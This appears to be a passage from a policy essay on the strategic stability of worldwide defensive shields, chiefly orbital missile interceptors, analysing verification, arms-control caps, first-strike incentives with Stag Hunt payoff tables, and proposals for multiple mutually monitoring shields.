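Reassuring a rival is also harder when its safety depends on retaliation. Russia would be reassured about an American missile shield if it knew that enough of its warheads could get through. But the same missiles could carry out a first strike, so proof that the shield can't stop Russia from retaliating is also evidence that it can't stop Russia from attacking. The United States might accept this, since it has relied on deterrence against Russia for decades. It would be much less willing to let the same information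 reach North Korea, whose missiles the shield is meant to stop.

In 2011 the United States invited Russia to use its own sensors to watch an SM-3 test. Some members of Congress feared that Russia might use American data to defeat the interceptors, or pass it on, and Congress restricted the sharing of classified missile-defense information with Russia.

Coe and Vaynman suggest using an outside monitor that would report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to believe that the monitor was impartial and that no spy had infiltrated it. That trust broke down in Iraq. The Foresight Institute hopes that cryptography could replace some of it. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let a controller prove that its shield follows agreed rules while keeping the details secret. The institute compares this to a sniffer dog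 that reveals only whether a bag contains explosives.

The method could prove something about a particular program and its input data, but not that the controller had no second program or that the sensors were reporting accurately. The Foresight Institute recognises the sensor problem and notes that a system that watches people while hiding what it sees is hard to check for leaks. A proof about a shield's software would therefore be most useful alongside physical limits that inspectors could measure for themselves.

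Political change makes every assurance less reliable, but it might also make states more willing to accept inspection. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can help rivals reach arms control agreements. If so, the shield's controller may be easier to draw into negotiations when its future intentions are in doubt than when its hostility is certain.

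### Tolerable without being purely defensive

The interceptors around Moscow were too few to stop an American retaliatory strike, and the United States tolerated them for three decades without ever agreeing that they were harmless.

The missile defences around Moscow were a greater concern for Britain, whose planners judged their nuclear force by whether it could destroy the city and could count on having only one submarine at sea. That submarine carried 16 missiles with three warheads each, 48 in all, while the Moscow system had 64 interceptors in the 1970s. Britain spent about a billion pounds on Chevaline, a programme that added decoys to its missiles and entered service in 1982. A limit on defences that two large rivals accept may therefore not reassure a smaller state, and a worldwide shield would extend over many smaller states.

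Whether a rival can accept a limit on interceptors also depends on how quickly the owner could build past it. Suppose a rival expects 200 of its warheads to survive a first strike and wants at least 50 to arrive in retaliation. If each interceptor stops one warhead, the rival can accept up to 150 interceptors. An agreement caps them at 100, and the rival would need two years to add decoys if the owner broke the cap. An owner that can build 20 interceptors a year would take two and a half years to reach 150, so the rival has time to respond. An owner that can build 60 a year would reach 150 in ten months, before the rival could add decoys, so the cap offers little reassurance.

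By this test, interceptors in orbit are less alarming as a missile shield than they first appear, but more alarming as a weapon against satellites. Adding 1,600 of them would let the shield stop only about two more missiles launched together, according to Congressional Budget Office figures. Each new interceptor adds to the threat to satellites as soon as it reaches orbit.

The objections do much more to show that rivals could tolerate some worldwide shields than that any such shield could be purely defensive. The exceptions are systems that can do only one harmless thing, such as a vaccine against a single disease. If a shield can act against many kinds of threat in other people's countries, numerical caps, shared control and inspection can limit what its controller could do with it or slow the controller down, but they can't remove the possibility that it will be used against states that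 have no part in controlling it.

A missile shield that Russia and China can accept must leave them able to retaliate, so it can't protect its owner from an all-out attack by either of them. It might still stop an accidental launch or a small attack by someone else. North Korea would have no reason to accept such a shield, because it would be built to defeat small forces like North Korea's.

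## Shields under rival controllers

A state that can't persuade a rival to limit its worldwide shield may build one of its own. Whether a second shield makes both states safer depends on what the two shields can do to each other.

Some shields can't harm each other. If two states each ran a worldwide vaccination campaign against smallpox, neither could use its vaccine to make the other's fail. Interceptors in orbit can harm each other because they can also destroy satellites, including those that carry the rival's interceptors. Two software shields could also clash if each had to remove hostile code from the world's computers, because each would find the other's code there and might treat it as hostile.

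Two governments whose shields can disable each other face a security dilemma even if neither wants the other's territory. Each may want only to keep its own shield working, but satellites that can shoot down an approaching attacker can also attack the other shield first.

### When striking first pays

Suppose states A and B each have a shield that the other's shield could disable. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A, and B faces the same choice.

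| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1 | 0.1 |
| **A strikes** | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Neither state is greedy, since both prefer peace to a successful attack. These are the preferences of the Stag Hunt, and A's only reason to strike is fear that B will.

If A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B will strike, holding back is worth 0.73 on average and striking is worth 0.61. If A thinks the chance is 60 percent, holding back is worth 0.46 and striking 0.52. The two are equal at 50 percent, so A does better to hold back only while it thinks the chance is lower than that. A might put the chance at 5 percent in a quiet year. In a crisis, if B's satellites start to change orbit, A's estimate could rise quickly, and any precaution A then took would raise B's estimate of the chance that A will strike.

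Now suppose the shields barely harm each other. A state that holds back gets at least 0.9 even if its rival strikes first, while striking is worth 0.7 whatever the rival does. Holding back is therefore always the better choice, and each government can work out that the other has no reason to strike.

Shields can also fall between these two cases. The next table uses the numbers from the first example, except for what a state has left if it waits and its rival strikes.

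| What the state has left | Holding back is better while the chance of a strike is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 100% |

So a shield doesn't have to be invulnerable, as long as a state that waits ends up no worse off than if both had struck at once.

### The 1980s debate about opposing shields

Nitze's plan would have ended with both superpowers behind shields. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for Congress, reports that the Reagan administration meant to decide in the early or mid-1990s whether to develop them.

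According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), if two sides had comparable defenses in space, each could gain a great deal by attacking the other's first. The Pentagon office in charge of the programme had not seriously studied this situation and had assumed that American technology would stay ahead.

An attack on a shield needs less advanced technology than the shield does. Most of the weapons under study would have become usable against satellites before they became powerful or precise enough to stop missiles. The attacker also chooses the moment, and could arrange its orbits so that its satellites briefly outnumbered the other side's over its own missile fields. It might not have to destroy much. *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System*, a Heritage Foundation paper sympathetic to the programme, accepted that a successful attack on enough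 key elements could stop the whole system from working.

An attacker's gain depends on how many enemy satellites each of its own can destroy. The first American design had a few hundred satellites, each carrying about ten interceptors. Suppose A and B each have 100 such satellites, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. If A fires two interceptors at each of B's satellites, it destroys about 96 of them. This uses up the interceptors from 20 of A's satellites, so A has 80 fully armed satellites left and B has about 4.

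Suppose instead that each side has 1,000 satellites with one interceptor each. A could fire all 1,000 and destroy about 800 of B's satellites, but A would then have no interceptors left, and B would still have 200. For the same reason, missiles favour the side that strikes first when each carries ten warheads but not when each carries one.

Brilliant Pebbles, a later design, gave each interceptor its own small satellite and sensor, so the shield no longer needed separate satellites to find targets. Lair and colleagues describe the interceptors planned for Golden Dome as more or less the same idea. Such a shield has fewer key parts for a rival to attack. But a rival that wanted only to fire its own missiles could still destroy only the few interceptors near its launch sites.

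Lasers would bring back the advantage of striking first, because one laser could fire at many satellites. The Heritage Foundation's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* reports the critics' argument that weapons acting at the speed of light would make a first strike more tempting. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that if two such systems fought, at best each would disable the other, and both countries would return to relying on retaliation. At worst, only the side that struck first would still have a shield, and it could then blackmail the other.

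Satellites can protect themselves by changing orbit, hiding, releasing decoys, carrying armour or shooting back. The Office of Technology Assessment said it was not credible to claim flatly that these measures would work or would fail, because the answer depended on the details of both sides' systems. It also thought that two sides might avoid the danger by agreeing on precisely balanced deployments and on rules that kept both systems safe, though such an agreement might not be verifiable.

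### Forces in close contact

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which considers a world where states can build weapons in enormous numbers, Gubrud argued that no such balance would hold at sea or in space. No border separates the two sides there, as one does on land, so their machines would mix together.

An attacker could secretly order all its machines, shortly beforehand, to strike everywhere at the same moment. The victim might have programmed its forces to fire back automatically, but the warning could travel no faster than light, and each machine would need time to process it. The closer together the two forces were, the less time the victim's machines would have to respond. Adding machines to either side would bring the forces closer together and so make a surprise attack more effective.

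If each side had 7,800 satellites spread evenly in orbit at an altitude of 500 kilometres, the nearest enemy satellite would be roughly 140 kilometres away on average. An interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second would take about 35 seconds to get there. With four times as many satellites on each side, it would take about 17 seconds, and with a hundred times as many, between 3 and 4 seconds.

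These times weaken Gubrud's argument as it applies to interceptors. A radio signal can reach the far side of the Earth in a fraction of a second, so a victim that had automated its response could launch its own interceptors before most of the attacker's arrived. His argument is much stronger for lasers, which would hit before any warning could help.

Automatic fire has its own dangers. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* considers a rule that would require human approval for any shot in normal times but let the system fire by itself during a crisis. Such a rule gives an enemy more reason to attack by surprise, before the system is on alert. People have even less time to decide when a satellite has to protect itself than when it has to stop a missile.

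If both sides switched to automatic fire in a crisis, an error on either side could start a battle. If each shield had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of mistaking an ordinary manoeuvre for an attack, there would be about a 6 percent chance that at least one of them would do so during a 30-day crisis. Nobody knows the real figure, and it would be hard to find out. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that no existing system had to work without human intervention while an enemy was trying to destroy it.

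Gubrud also doubted that two rivals would ever be exactly equal. A state that knew its technology was slightly worse might build up early and in secret, then feel it had to use its lead before losing it. A state with a large old arsenal might see a competitor growing quickly and attack while still ahead.

Gubrud agreed that nuclear weapons should discourage all this, but he thought a commander might believe that the fighting would stay in the contested zones, away from anyone's cities. A battle between satellites makes that belief easier to hold because it can be fought without killing anyone. But a state that lost its shield and its warning satellites in an afternoon might expect missiles to follow.

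His remedy was a general treaty banning weapons in orbit and ground-based weapons aimed at objects in space. This would keep rival shields out of orbit, where they are most exposed to each other. The ban on ground-based weapons would be hard to apply today, because the same interceptor can hit a warhead or a satellite, as the American navy showed in 2008. He made a partial exception for settlements far out in space, which a surprise attack could not reach in time, but he did not expect them to help soon.

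### Many shields that distrust each other

The Foresight Institute prefers many shields that monitor each other because it thinks a single controller would be more dangerous. A controller powerful enough to protect the whole world would attract people who wanted that power for themselves. Even a good controller could be blackmailed or captured, and its mistakes would affect everyone. Other states might attack early to stop it from taking over.

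The institute adds three safeguards to the idea that the other shields would combine against one that misbehaved. The shields' rules would be public, and people would test them in simulations first. Other states could then judge a shield by what its construction allows it to do, instead of guessing what its owner might decide. All the owners would deploy at the same time, and they would sign mutual defense pacts, as NATO members have done.

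Whether the other shields could restrain an attacker depends on what an attack costs. Suppose three states have 100 satellites each.

| Satellites lost for each one destroyed | A attacks B and then C | B and C together attack A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Disables both and has 80 left | Succeed and have 190 left |
| 1 | Has none left after disabling B | Succeed and have 100 left |
| 3 | Destroys 33 of B's and runs out | Destroy 67 of A's and run out |

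In the top row, a single attacker can defeat everyone, so having more shields gives no protection. In the bottom row, nobody can defeat anyone, so there is no reason to strike first, but the others also can't stop an owner who abuses its shield. The institute's plan needs the conditions in the middle row, where no single state can disable another's shield and keep its own, but two states together can disable a shield.

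When attacking is easy, adding shield owners raises the risk of a strike. If one strike could disable every other shield and each rival had a 10 percent chance of launching one, a state with one rival would face a risk well below the 50 percent limit in the two-player example. With seven rivals, the chance that at least one would strike is 52 percent.

The plan also depends on the others noticing the offence and being willing to act. Owners would notice an attack on a satellite or a laboratory, but they would not always notice the leaks of sensor data that the institute worries about. The institute suggests that every automated system able to kill should carry a recorder, with the footage made public after a delay of perhaps twenty years at first. The footage would help historians, but it would come too late for a coalition, which would need to know within minutes who fired first.

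The institute's main historical example is Europe after the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, when many states kept a balance of power for a long time. That balance kept any one state from conquering the rest, though Napoleon came close. It didn't prevent frequent wars between the great powers, and a war between worldwide shields could do much more damage.

### Who deploys first

Two states with finished shields might deter each other, but they would not finish at the same time. The first to complete its constellation could shoot down the rockets carrying its rival's satellites, so the state that was behind would have a reason to attack before the leader finished.

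The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the Soviet Union might attack the American satellites as they went up, which might prevent the United States from ever finishing the system. The early satellites would be too far apart to defend each other well. The Soviet Union could also destroy a few at a time in peacetime, or place "space mines" in orbit, satellites that follow others and explode on command.

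The numbers in the two-player example can describe the choice of the state that is behind. Suppose attacking the unfinished shield is worth 0.7 to that state, while living beside the finished shield is worth 1 if its owner leaves others alone and 0.1 if the owner uses it to keep them out of space. The state should then wait only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the owner will leave it alone.

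The leader could try to protect its satellites by declaring zones that no other state's satellites may enter. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the American designs would require the United States to control parts of space on its own. A rival could reasonably see this as the exclusion it feared. Anti-satellite weapons are also easier to build than shields, so each side would have a reason to put such weapons in orbit early. The race to control space could therefore begin years before anyone had a working shield.

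Reagan's officials wanted Moscow to deploy defenses alongside the United States but would not give it a veto. They argued that the United States would be safer even if it deployed them alone, because Soviet missiles would be less able to achieve their military aims. They also argued that if defenses were cheaper than missiles, equal spending by the two countries would keep reducing what Soviet missiles could do. This argument assumes the Soviet Union would respond only with more missiles, but it could also have attacked the defense's satellites. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* calls the general mistake the "fallacy of the last move", which means judging a step as if the other side would never respond to it.

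According to the Heritage Foundation, Moscow opposed the American programme because it feared the United States would be first to deploy defenses in space. One side could have a shield long before the other does. A state that launched four satellites a day, roughly what the Congressional Budget Office's design needs for replacements alone, would take more than five years to put up all 7,800. At 20 a day it would take about 13 months. Faster launches would complete the shield sooner but give the other side less time to respond or negotiate.

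Two rivals could deploy in equal steps, each waiting for the other to complete a step before starting the next. With steps of 500 satellites, a side that cheated at the first step would have 500 satellites against none, while a side that cheated at the tenth would have 5,000 against 4,500. The early steps would carry the most risk, so they should be small. By the earlier rough arithmetic, a constellation of fewer than about 50 interceptors would on average have less than one within reach of a rocket carrying satellites, so it could not reliably keep a rival out of space.

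No pair of states has tried this. The Foresight Institute hopes engineers will be able to design and simulate some of these systems long before anyone can build them, which would leave time to agree on rules. But it also says designing them in advance adds to the danger, because a state with a finished design could deploy quickly once it became possible to build.

### What would decide the outcome

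Whether rival shields threaten each other depends partly on physics and partly on weapons or agreements that don't exist.

| Feature | What makes holding back safer | How well anyone knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets per weapon | Each satellite can destroy no more than one other | The arithmetic is sound, but hit rates against satellites that dodge or use decoys are guesses |
| Separation | The shields stay on their owners' territory or far apart | Well known: constellations in low orbit have to cross each other's paths |
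| Speed of attack | Weapons take longer to arrive than an automatic response takes to start | Well known for interceptors, a guess for lasers in space |
| Key parts | Each satellite finds its own targets | Plausible on paper, with little testing |
| Number of owners | Two can disable a third, but one can't disable another and keep its own shield | A guess, including whether the others would act |
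| Order of deployment | Small, equal steps | A guess, since no states have tried it |

The values in the two-player example are also invented, and the value of striking first matters most. If a successful first strike were worth 0.9 instead of 0.7, a state would do better to strike once it thought the chance of an attack was above 25 percent. The value of a successful first strike depends on what the winner could do with the only working shield, which depends on whether the loser could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the loser still had submarines that the winner could not find and enough missiles to get through the winner's shield, the winner would gain little.
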